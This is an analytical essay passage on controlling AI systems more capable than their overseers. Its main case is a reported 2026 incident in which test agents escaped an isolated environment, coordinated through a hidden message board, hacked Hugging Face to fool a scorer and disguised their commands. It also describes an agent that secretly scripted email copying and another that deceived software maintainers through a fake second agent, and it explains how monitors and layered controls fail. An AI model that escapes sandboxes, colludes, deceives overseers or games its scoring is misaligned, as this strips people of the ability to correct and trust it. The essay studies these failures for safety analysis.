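| 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |

Closing five more routes halves the risk from accidents but barely reduces the risk from the strong searcher, which still has an even chance of finding a route when only one is left. An engineer's experience of preventing accidents, where closing 99% of the routes is a good result, is therefore a poor guide to the danger from an agent that searches.

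The result depends most on the assumption that the agent is trying to reach the harmful outcome, though perhaps only as a step towards something else, such as a higher score on a test. If the harm is only a side effect, the agent is not searching for it, and the risk depends on how many effective ways of reaching its actual goal happen to be harmful. An agent that is searching also reacts to defences, unlike a flood. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* warns that people who rule out one strategy will tend to get the nearest one they have not blocked.

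Some routes must also remain open for the agent's skill to make a difference. The example fixes the total at 1,000, but a more capable agent may be able to use routes that no one could use before. Then *n* grows along with *p*, and if the agent is cognitively uncontainable, people cannot say by how much.

Whether the agent finds each route independently matters less. If a single blind spot hid all ten routes, so that the agent found either all of them or none, its chance would fall from 99.9% to 50%. This is somewhat plausible for a system that learned mostly from human writing, because it may share our oversights. But 50% is still fifty times the accident rate. Failed attempts that exposed the agent would probably help people more, but the example excludes them by assuming that every open route works the first time.

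### Tests that a weak system passes

A good test record can mislead people even without deception. The weak searcher in the table gets past the defences about 1% of the time, so developers who tested it thirty times would most likely see no failures. The same defences would fail almost every time against a successor that could find half the open routes.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a possibility he called the treacherous turn. A system with goals that conflict with those of its makers behaves well while it is weak, then stops once it is too strong for them to correct. According to Arbital, a system that models people well enough can work out what behaviour they want, and that they will change its preferences or stop its growth if they learn that it will behave differently later. Hiding that it will do so then serves its goals, whatever those goals are.

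Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a system is waiting for an opportunity to act against them. If a waiting system and a well-disposed one would both pass every test, then by Bayes' theorem the probability stays at 10% no matter how many tests the system passes. Tests are informative only if the two kinds of system would sometimes behave differently, perhaps because the waiting one misjudges when people are watching.

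Such mistakes seem likely at first, since a system could try to deceive people before it was good at it. A commenter on the Arbital page argued that designers should aim for controls that work across a wide range of abilities, including the middle levels at which systems are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. A clumsy attempt at deception would be valuable evidence, unless developers just trained the system until they stopped noticing such attempts, which could leave them with a system that had only become better at hiding its deception.

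### What the laboratories had foreseen in 2026

In 2026, several AI companies unintentionally tested the argument with systems that were not generally superhuman. In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of agents when they escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations during tests, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

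OpenAI had prepared for part of this. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists the risks its controls were meant to address: uncontrolled traffic to the internet, the use of prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into a model's network activity. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment. For about a decade, it had also studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend.

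Agents meant to work separately found a way to communicate, which OpenAI had not expected. They also found previously unknown flaws in supporting software and reached the internet by indirect paths. OpenAI concluded that agents can combine weaknesses into lines of attack that people may miss when they assess each weakness separately. This is a serious problem for any plan that is a list, because the combinations quickly outnumber the items. Twenty weaknesses make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

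The scale was unexpected too. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to examine the records at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in all. With that many agents, no single one has to be very capable. If each of 20,000 agents had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out, the probability that at least one would succeed would be about 86%, and that agent could then tell the others.

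Even the agents' aim was hard to guess. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had assumed that they attacked Hugging Face to steal answers to their tasks. Her *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) explains that they had already found a general way to work out the answers. They believed that an automated scorer would also check how they got the answers, and most of the attackers were looking for information about the scorer to help them fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. People would not have predicted this by asking what a very clever agent would do. The episode fits Arbital's point that a program can surprise people without being more capable than they are.

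The events were foreseeable, and some people at OpenAI had seen the signs well before July. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and that the staff on call traced it to the agents but decided not to stop the test. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise what the messages meant. An organisation can therefore be effectively unaware of a danger that some of its members know about.

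The industry's critics blame many of the incidents on ordinary security lapses, and OpenAI's own account partly supports them. The company had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors in use by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may somewhat overstate what monitoring would have caught in July, since OpenAI had studied the incident closely by August. Still, it suggests that OpenAI could have used stronger defences than the ones the agents defeated.

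### Learning from small failures

AI systems improve gradually and unevenly, so people may be able to learn from minor failures before a major one is possible. The July incident offers some support for this hope. The agents were good at finding security flaws, but they often interfered with one another and wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. It called the incident a "warning shot", paused some training and tightened its controls.

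OpenAI had already had an opportunity to learn earlier that month. It blocked the routes it knew about on 5 and 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on the 7th. By the 8th, agents had regained access to the internet by another route. As the thousand-routes example would suggest, closing one route makes little difference to an agent that can find several others.

Other lessons came late because companies were slow to notice or disclose incidents. Anthropic found its three incidents only after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Google confirmed in September, after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*, that its model had hacked three companies in May. The Australian prime minister complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal that one of its agents had got into a government statistics portal in June. All these delays appear in the Associated Press timeline. The incidents at Anthropic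 and Meta involved the same problem in an outside firm's test environment, so an early report from one company might have helped the other.

Better reporting could shorten the delay. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs and no resulting harm. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that developers should record near misses like these in a common format so that others can compare them. On 16 October three US agencies published voluntary practices that define such "control incidents". The practices are mainly for companies that train and test advanced agents.

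A report that identifies a particular flaw lets people close one more route, but they might be able to stop the agent from looking for routes if they learned why it was looking. METR has asked for investigations into such causes, which would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's fixes deal with the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation could take weeks or months. By then the developer may have moved on to a more capable model. In August, METR's own investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

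Fixing the cause of one problem can create another. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control*, the company thought the behaviour might have come from training meant to help models resist prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in the text a model reads.

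People can learn from small failures only as long as they can see them, and Cotra doubts that they will get another warning as clear as July's. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and she thinks they could easily have concealed much more if they had been trying to fool human investigators. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, an agent had already disguised a command it ran. Cotra also forecasts that within six months agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden, unauthorised presence inside an AI company. That forecast is a personal judgement, but her doubt about warnings does not depend on the date.

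### Precautions that need no list of events

The strongest objection to the argument about planning is that people can protect themselves without foreseeing particular events. They can limit a system's options and resources, for instance by keeping it off the internet or restricting how long it runs. This rules out whole classes of actions, including many that nobody has thought of. How much it helps depends on how far skill can make up for scarce resources, as when a strong chess player gives up a piece at the start and can still beat a weaker opponent.

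Restrictions also make a system less useful, so developers relax them. OpenAI's agents needed to install software, so the company gave them access to an internal service that supplied it, and they got out through that service. Even without any such connection, people would still have to read the system's answers, which is all Vinge's prisoner needed to escape.

OpenAI now recommends several overlapping, independent controls. If three controls each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a thousand times. An agent that searches for weaknesses can undermine that independence by using one breach to weaken the next control. Axios reports that in July the agents that got into OpenAI's own systems were able to read credentials for its security monitoring tool. If three controls share a password store, the chance that all three fail together may be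 closer to one in ten than to one in a thousand.

Proven limits are stronger, because a proof can cover every action the system might take. But a proof applies to a description of the system, and the real system may differ from that description or change later. OpenAI warns that companies cannot establish security guarantees once and then rely on them, since unrelated changes made over days or weeks can combine to open a gap. People can also tie a drastic response to a broad trigger. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a practical use of Halpern and Rêgo's virtual move, because staff can stop the agent without understanding what it is doing, although they still need an alert.

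Not building a system removes every way it could have caused harm. This precaution depends least on foresight, but a developer can apply it only to its own systems. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September over safety concerns, but it expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach abilities comparable to those of the July agents soon. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a conference in November that companies intend to make entities far more powerful than people, and asked how people could retain power over them forever. Anyone who relies on restraint alone has to persuade every developer able to build such systems.

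The most important assumption in the thousand-routes example is that the agent is searching for the harmful outcome. If the system has no motive to do so, the ten open routes matter only in accidents, and the risk drops from 99.9% to about 1%. Judging by the July records, motive can make a large difference in practice. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those. Agents that could stop and report an impossible task would have had much less reason to look for a way out. OpenAI also found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test.

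Motives can shift under pressure, though. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to go. Other agents saw the same message board and refused to take part. To rely on a system's motives, developers would have to know which kind of agent they had. They could not learn this from good behaviour in tests if the agent might be waiting for an opportunity. In July they could have learned a good deal by reading what the agents wrote as they worked, because the agents described their attempts to cheat quite explicitly.

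## How far superior skill goes: handicap games, forecasting and persuasion

Chess players can measure how far skill makes up for fewer resources by playing odds games. The stronger player starts without some of their pieces, and the handicap that makes the match even shows how much material the gap in skill is worth.

### Chess without a rook

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that learned the game by playing against itself. Nineteen players met at a club in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 to play versions of it built for handicap games. Each player had 90 minutes for a game, plus 30 seconds a move. Leela played at blitz speed, a form of chess in which each side has only a few minutes for the game. One home computer ran up to 12 of its games at once.

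Leela started 31 of the 38 games without a rook, and won 18 of them, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. Its opponents in these games had an average rating of 2166, a little below master level, and its score against them corresponds to a rating of 2321. With so few games, the margin of error is at least 100 points either way. The 2321 estimate may also be slightly low, because 12 of the 17 opponents were aged 12 to 23, and young players' ratings often lag behind their strength.

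Everyone who beat Leela at rook odds had an accuracy of at least 97%, measured by comparing their moves with those Stockfish ranks highest, and some people lost with accuracies of 90 to 92%. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that people had to play almost perfectly to win, because they partly restate the result: anyone who lets a large advantage slip loses accuracy for doing so. Leela won by keeping the position so complicated that people eventually overlooked something or ran short of time, although players of this level can usually work out such deep complications if they have enough time.

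The blitz results suggest that more time to think helps human players a lot. Playing without a rook against grandmasters in the world's top 50, Leela won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9. Each side usually had three minutes, plus two seconds per move. Leela's results correspond to a rating of 2909, nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Leela moved quickly in both settings, so most of the difference probably comes from the extra time its opponents had in Jerusalem. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost a blitz match at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5.

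Leela's normal rating is above 3600, so these results suggest that playing without a rook lowers its rating by about 1,300 points against people with plenty of time and about 700 points in blitz. These figures are very rough because the calculation treats engine and human ratings as one scale, when they are on different scales.

In March 2026 the project tried a larger handicap. Leela started without its queen and its opponent without a knight, and the project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, when most players had three minutes per game and no added time. The organisers then allowed an extra second per move. In more than 400 games on those terms, only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, came out ahead,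 by 20 to 14. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second per move added over a minute to a typical win.

In *Queen for Knight challenge*, a discussion among chess programmers, Christopher Whittington (2026) objected that people make careless mistakes too easily at these speeds for the results to prove anything. Kaufman, who runs the handicap programs, replied that a strong grandmaster in a three-minute game plays about as well as an ordinary 2200 player with half an hour. But he accepted that the program would perform several hundred rating points worse at long time limits.

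Slow games at the highest level are rare, and the human won the best-known match. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old grandmaster and former US champion, had an hour per game and beat Leela, which played without a knight, by 4.5 to 3.5. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* attributes his two wins to closed positions with symmetrical pawns, which have long been a weakness of chess engines. Uri Blass, in *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, expects top players who scored evenly at some handicap to learn from the experience and do better in a rematch. Xiong fits this pattern, since he had a losing record on his first day.

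### Playing for human mistakes

An amateur with a large enough advantage can beat a superhuman chess program. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes a 2023 experiment against Stockfish 14. titotal was rated about 1100, which gives a roughly one in 1.3 million chance of winning on equal terms. titotal won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen, and about half when it started without two bishops. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal took around fifty games to win one.

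The same handicap helps a person much less against Leela than against Stockfish, although the two programs are about equally strong in ordinary chess. In blitz, a person needs a rating of about 2400, close to International Master strength, to break even when Leela plays without a queen. The time limit probably explains part of the difference, but the two programs are also built on different assumptions about their opponents.

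A chess engine normally assumes that its opponent will find the best reply to each move it considers. Suppose it must choose between two moves in a bad position. Move A loses slowly against any sensible play. Move B loses at once to one difficult reply but wins against everything else. An engine that assumes the best reply will choose A. But if people find the difficult reply only 60% of the time, B would win 40% of the games and A hardly any.

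*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) measured the effect by having Leela play without its queen against a fixed opponent. The table gives Leela's win rate by the number of positions it examined per move.

| Positions examined | Standard search | Search with a fallible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With standard search, searching further eventually made Leela worse at handicap chess, because it found the answers to its own traps and stopped setting them. Joshi's version examines an opponent's replies only briefly and then fixes the probability of each one, so further search improves Leela's own moves but leaves the simulated opponent as fallible as before. The change raised the handicap programs' ratings against people online by about 150 points.

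The developers also trained Leela to exploit human weaknesses, using games at knight odds against an engine that imitates strong human players (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). The resulting program beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at knight odds, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses in games of 15 minutes a side. Earlier that year, an ordinary version of Leela had lost 7–3 to David Navara, a stronger grandmaster, at the same handicap.

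*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares the approach to rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random cannot be exploited, but gains no advantage over an opponent who always plays rock. Always playing paper beats that opponent but loses if they switch to scissors. Leela takes a similar risk when it retreats a knight to avoid an exchange or steers the game into pawn structures that people rarely see. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that in handicap chess, creating and maintaining tension matters much more than playing the best moves.

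Limits on a superhuman system's resources might therefore contain it if the people enforcing them never made a mistake, but still fail if the system can predict which mistakes they tend to make. Testing the limits with an attacker that assumes perfect defenders could make them look much safer than they are.

### Why people win by simplifying

titotal's strategy at queen odds was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, titotal started with 39 points against Stockfish's 30, an advantage of 30%. After exchanging all the bishops and knights, the count would be 27 to 18, an advantage of 50%. In Jerusalem, the people who beat Leela also did it by simplifying into endgames they could win.

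Exchanging pieces also reduces the engine's options. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* had played only about 15 ordinary games, but eventually beat Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. Once Leela had only a few pieces left, the reader could check each of its possible moves for danger. A simple endgame is much closer to noughts and crosses than a full chessboard is, so a weaker player can again prepare an answer to every move. Outside games, people with a large advantage in resources might also be able to use it to limit a system's options instead of trying to outplay it.

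Players need some skill to take advantage of extra material. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player of International Master strength, perhaps 600 to a player rated 1800, and only about 50 to an average eight-year-old. A child with an extra knight will probably soon lose a piece anyway. When titotal was a child, titotal's father could win their games without his queen, but Stockfish could not do the same against titotal as an adult.

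The largest collections of handicap games are less reliable than the matches. Leela's handicap programs had played more than a million games online by December 2025, but *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* warns that the results probably make Leela look too strong. People who start winning consistently tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing carry on because they find it interesting. Many also copy Leela's fast pace, which makes them play worse. A reader added that people may resign early because the games are unrated and Leela always accepts a rematch. One person played more than a thousand games, which produced a visible spike in one of the graphs. Prize money and a set number of games removed most of these problems in Jerusalem.

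### How people beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, people have beaten superhuman programs without any handicap. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used that copy's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

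The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. It builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround the group with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect that the whole ring is in danger until it is too late to save it. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently, without help from a computer.

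The attacking program beats KataGo but is otherwise weak at Go, and amateurs can beat it. KataGo easily beats those same amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can describe this circle, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats. Measuring a capability gap against ordinary opponents can therefore miss a weakness that a specialised opponent finds.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with the ring pattern to its training. The new version stopped losing to the original attacker, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers that beat it. One won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. According to *Beyond the Board*, its win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 positions. The developer then trained KataGo on the new attacks, but another attacker still won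 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move, far more than the roughly 64 needed for superhuman play.

Tseng and colleagues also tried iterated adversarial training, with nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to defend against them. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of its games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. It won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096, so the defence had made this attack much harder. But the final attacker from the nine rounds, trained with about a quarter of the defender's computing power, won 42% of its games even at 65,536 positions per move.

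Changing the design of the neural network did not remove the weakness either. *Vision transformer* describes a new Go program that uses a different kind of network and plays just below superhuman strength. It still loses to ring attacks. The same weakness affects at least five other superhuman programs. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, since a program that only plays itself may never learn about positions it does not create.

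These results are the best evidence that people can beat a system far more capable than they are. But the attackers had advantages that people might not have against a more general system. They could run a copy of KataGo as often as they liked, it did not learn from its defeats, and they could lose thousands of practice games without harm. The results also count against the proposed safeguard of using one superhuman system to guard against another. If the guard has a weakness like KataGo's, a less capable system could get past it.

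### What a chessboard leaves out

In chess, both players see the whole board, know all the legal moves and agree on when the game starts. titotal, who used the experiment to argue that intelligence does not always beat resources, accepts that the real world has secrets, new technology and betrayal, which favour the more intelligent side. But people could also have an advantage far greater than an extra queen. If they discovered a hostile system early, it might still depend on them for electricity and hardware, and they could work together against it.

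Discovering an AI's hostile plan early is also a contest of skill, as a reader of titotal's essay pointed out. Chess has no equivalent of the treacherous turn, because neither player can hide that the game has started. A chess handicap is also hard to reverse, since a player can promote a pawn but cannot earn money, make allies or recruit the other side's pieces. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) summarises the view she is criticising, which includes the claim that superhuman systems would gradually gain power and resources because of their greater intelligence. If they can, a handicap large enough today may be too small later.

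Chess also involves little luck. Outside games, chance can ruin a good plan, and some critics think this limits how much even a superhuman planner could gain.

### Does chance limit a superhuman planner?

In *AI Will Change the World, but Won't Take It Over by Playing "3-Dimensional Chess"* (2022), the Harvard computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that the real world is so chaotic that greater intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans. AI systems might greatly outperform people at short tasks, but people could use those systems as tools and make the long-term decisions themselves. An AI system that planned for the long term would then have little advantage over people with such tools.

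Suppose that small errors in a forecast double every two days, as can happen in a chaotic system. A forecaster whose initial measurements are 1,000 times more precise can predict only about 20 days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000. Each further thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days.

Planners can get around much of this unpredictability by changing their plans as they go. A chess engine doesn't have to choose its 40th move at the start of the game, and a company or an army can leave later decisions until they are needed. Small advantages can also add up. An agent that wins 52% of independent, equally important contests has about an 89% chance of being ahead after 1,000 of them, although the advantage would hardly show after ten. Chance therefore protects people better against a long-term plan that can't be corrected than against a system that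 acts often and sees the results. It also makes it harder for people to foresee the events they are trying to prepare for.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, turned a similar view into testable predictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that these tasks contain a large amount of unavoidable error and that people already perform close to the limit it sets.

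The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, makes the idea of a limit precise. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it did not, so lower is better. If an event has a chance *p* of happening and somebody forecasts *q*, their expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²

No forecaster can reduce the first term by choosing a better *q*. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecast has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 60% scores 0.22, so a superhuman forecaster would gain very little over somebody already that close. But *p* depends on what a forecaster knows. A candidate who seems to have a 70% chance of winning based on the polls might have a 90% or 40% chance to somebody who could make better use of other evidence, and nobody knows how much of the remaining error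 is unavoidable.

Results from 2025 were mixed. An AI system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer cup run by Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, ahead of most of the several hundred people who entered. In a separate Metaculus tournament that spring, however, a team of ten professional forecasters clearly beat a team of the ten best AI entries. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in October that its most accurate human forecasters had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081, adjusted for question difficulty, against 0.101 for the best AI model. It projected that AI would catch up around the end of 2026. These comparisons supported Narayanan and Kapoor at the time, but the models tested are now well out of date, so the results cannot settle whether the prediction still holds.

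Their prediction about persuasion is more doubtful. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz while either a person or an AI model tried to influence them. The human persuaders were also paid to succeed, but the model was more persuasive, whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one. Following its bad advice cost the quiz takers money, so this comes close to persuading people against their own interests. However, the stakes were small and the human persuaders were not professionals.

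*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This is strong evidence against the idea that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion. It does not quite refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, since somebody who gives to a good cause may not be acting against their own interests. It also doesn't show that AI could persuade anyone of anything, because a method can be three times as effective as another and still fail with most people.

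Persuasion matters more to this argument than forecasting because it can turn skill into resources. The chess engine Leela can't persuade its opponent to return the rook it gave up as a handicap. But a system better than professionals at raising money could start with very little and persuade people to give it more, including some of the people responsible for limiting its resources.

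## Managing an agent that knows more than you do

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio, disagree about whether people could control AI systems more intelligent than they are. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Hinton said that nature has few examples of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton compared the task to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult, and said the difference in intelligence could be much greater.

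LeCun thinks managers already direct people who know more than they do. Entrepreneur quotes him as saying of future AI systems, "We're going to be their boss," and adding that he likes working with people who are smarter than he is. The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter* summarises a post in which he argued that the AI debate confuses intelligence with dominance. He pointed out that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become its boss, and that the urge to dominate varies from person to person. He has no doubt, though, that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain, as he says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026).

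Hinton offered his own exception at a science festival in Tenerife in October. He said a crying baby can direct its mother, who is far more capable, because her instincts push her to look after it. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports his conclusion that people should think of AI systems as mothers rather than assistants. The baby understands almost nothing of what its mother does, so its influence depends entirely on her caring about it.

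Control can also work without any goodwill. A fungus called *Ophiocordyceps* makes an infected ant climb a plant and bite into a leaf, where the ant dies and the fungus grows out of its body. The fungus seems to act on the ant's muscles, not its brain. Rudnick (2019), *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, discusses this example while defending the most extreme form of Hinton's view. Rudnick argues that a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every person, and that anyone who can limit what it does must be at least as intelligent as it is, so no person can limit it. The fungus shows that the second premise is false as a general rule, as does a locked door, which has no intelligence but can limit what a physicist does. Rudnick therefore restricts the premise to superintelligences, but a premise that applies only to the disputed case needs its own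 support.

### The heir who has to hire an adult

In 2023, Ajeya Cotra described a harder management problem, in which an eight-year-old with no adult allies inherits a trillion-dollar company. He needs somebody to run it until he grows up, and many adults apply because the prize is so large. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* quotes her explanation that interviews, work trials and references may not help him, because an applicant who intends to rob him can appear just as reasonable as one who would look after his interests.

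LeCun's manager is much better placed than Cotra's eight-year-old heir to manage someone who knows more. A chief executive who cannot understand the firm's tax lawyer can ask another lawyer, and has decades of experience in judging people. The heir would also reward the wrong skill, since the job would go to whoever best impressed a child. Cotra meant the heir's choice as an analogy for training, in which people reward a system according to their own understanding of what it has done.

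In other ways AI developers are better off than the heir. They make the candidates themselves, can repeat the same interview thousands of times with identical copies, and can often read what a candidate writes while it works out its answers. AI Impacts also counters that, in experience so far, people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software that is far better than they are, even when it makes many decisions for them. A driver who follows a navigation program no longer chooses the route but still picks the destination and can see whether the car has arrived, whereas the heir cannot see whether his company is being looted.

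### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modelled this kind of relationship in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). A principal has the formal right to choose a project, and an agent, who does the work for the principal, may know more about the projects. Some projects are so bad that choosing at random is worse than doing nothing. The principal has a probability *E* of learning which project is best for them, and the agent has a probability *e* of learning which is best for the agent. The same project is best for both with probability *a*.

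1. If the principal is informed, they choose their own favourite and get the best payoff, which counts as 1.
2. If only the agent is informed, the agent proposes its favourite and the principal approves it. The principal gets 1 if the favourites coincide and 0 if they do not.
3. If neither is informed, they do nothing and the principal gets 0.

The agent therefore makes the decision in practice whenever it is informed and the principal is not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Aghion and Tirole call this real authority. The principal's expected share of the best payoff is

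*E* + (1 − *E*)*ea*

The table shows what happens with a very well-informed agent (*e* = 0.95) as the principal comes to know less.

| Principal is informed (*E*) | Cases the agent decides | Principal's share if *a* = 0.9 | Principal's share if *a* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 5% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 50% of the time | 48% | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 5% of the time | 90% | 0.86 | 0.23 |

A principal who nearly always understands the choice loses very little, even when the agent's interests are quite different. A principal who understands only 5% of the choices still has the formal right to make them all but in practice makes almost none, and so does well only if the agent mostly wants the same things. LeCun and Hinton both expect *E* to be small but disagree about *a*. LeCun expects people to build systems with no wish to take over, while Hinton says that nobody yet knows how to ensure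 that.

In the model, trust can also lead people to stop checking. Suppose the principal in the bottom row could double *E* to 10% by studying more of the proposals. If *a* is 0.9, this raises their share by only 0.007, which is hardly worth the effort. If *a* is 0.2, it raises their share by 0.04, nearly six times as much. A principal who wrongly believes that *a* is high will skip the extra study and so take longer to discover the mistake.

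Aghion and Tirole also argued that principals should limit their interference because employees put less effort into finding good projects if the boss is likely to overrule them. A firm might even give its managers more subordinates than they can supervise closely, to keep them from interfering. An AI system probably would not reduce its effort for this reason, so its owners can check its work without that drawback, though checking still takes time.

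The basic model leaves out the most important possibility here, which is that the agent proposes a terrible project. Such projects exist in the model, but the agent never proposes one, so blind approval can't hurt the principal. Suppose instead that whenever the favourites differ, the agent's project makes the principal lose *L* times what the best project would have brought. Blind approval is then worth *a* − (1 − *a*)*L* on average, which is positive only if *L* is less than *a*/(1 − *a*). That limit is 9 when *a* = 0.9, but only 0.25 when *a* = 0.2. If the possible loss is 20 times the best payoff, even the principal whose agent shares their interests 90% of the time should refuse everything they don't understand. They then get a share of 0.05, compared with the 0.86 that blind approval had seemed to offer.

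So the right to refuse still protects people, but using it means giving up nearly everything the agent could have done for them. Companies may be unwilling to make that sacrifice if their competitors approve blindly and have been lucky so far. Nobody can calculate the limit for a real AI system, because *a* and *L* are unknown.

An agent can also manipulate the person who has the right to refuse. At the Toronto event, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, described an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent had submitted malicious code to a software project and needed the project's maintainers to accept it. According to Field, it created a second agent that posed as a user of the software and argued that the request was reasonable. The maintainers had formal authority over the code, but the agent tried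 to take real authority by giving them a false second opinion. The heir who phones an applicant's references could be deceived in the same way.

### What keeps human experts in line

People manage experts whose reasoning they cannot follow by relying on courts, rival experts, reputation, visible results, shared values and the power to dismiss. Some of these carry over to AI better than others.

Of the ways people manage human agents, courts seem the hardest to apply to an AI. Rudnick reports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that an AI system could break a contract without penalty, because it could have copies of itself in many places and so nobody could imprison or kill it. Courts can still punish the company that built or ran the system, which gives the company a reason to be careful. But this does not change the system's own reasons for acting, and a company that does not understand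 its system may not know how to be careful.

An AI can be hard to dismiss because it is hard to replace, even though, unlike an employee, it has no notice period or employment rights. A hospital that fires a surgeon hires another one, but a firm that switches off a system doing most of its work has to find people who still know how to do that work, or buy a similar system that may have the same faults. Dismissal is also of little use against an agent that has already copied itself elsewhere, or that its owners have no reason to suspect.

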